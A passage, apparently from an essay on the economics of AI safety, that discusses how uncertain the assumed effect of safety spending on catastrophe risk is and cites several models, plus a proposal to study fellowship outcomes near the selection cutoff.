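| Effect of safety spending on hazard | Exponent of −0.1 | Judgment |

The evidence is best for quantities that economists can observe in other industries. Some data support estimates of how strongly developers would respond to a tax. But at a given low tax rate, the strength of that response has little effect on the ratio of danger prevented to useful activity lost, because doubling the response roughly doubles both.

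The assumed effect of safety spending matters far more and has the least support. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a student, assumed that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5%, the low end of the 5% to 10% range a forum commenter suggested. The student was least confident about this input and noted that nobody had measured it. The exponent in this section's example implies about 7%. With the 0.1% to 10% range that Denkenberger and colleagues use, the $1 billion subsidy would lower the risk by 0.006 to 0.66 points.

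More elaborate models, including Jones's and Gan's, also depend on assumed inputs. Jones's results imply that 1% more safety spending lowers the risk by 0.06% to 0.7%, depending on the scenario, but these figures follow from assumptions about how effective the spending is.

Nobody can run a randomized trial on whether a catastrophe happens. NunoSempere suggests studying intermediate results instead, for example by comparing people who narrowly won a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. If both groups went on to do equally good safety research, the fellowship would have achieved little for those near the cutoff, even if a model had predicted otherwise.
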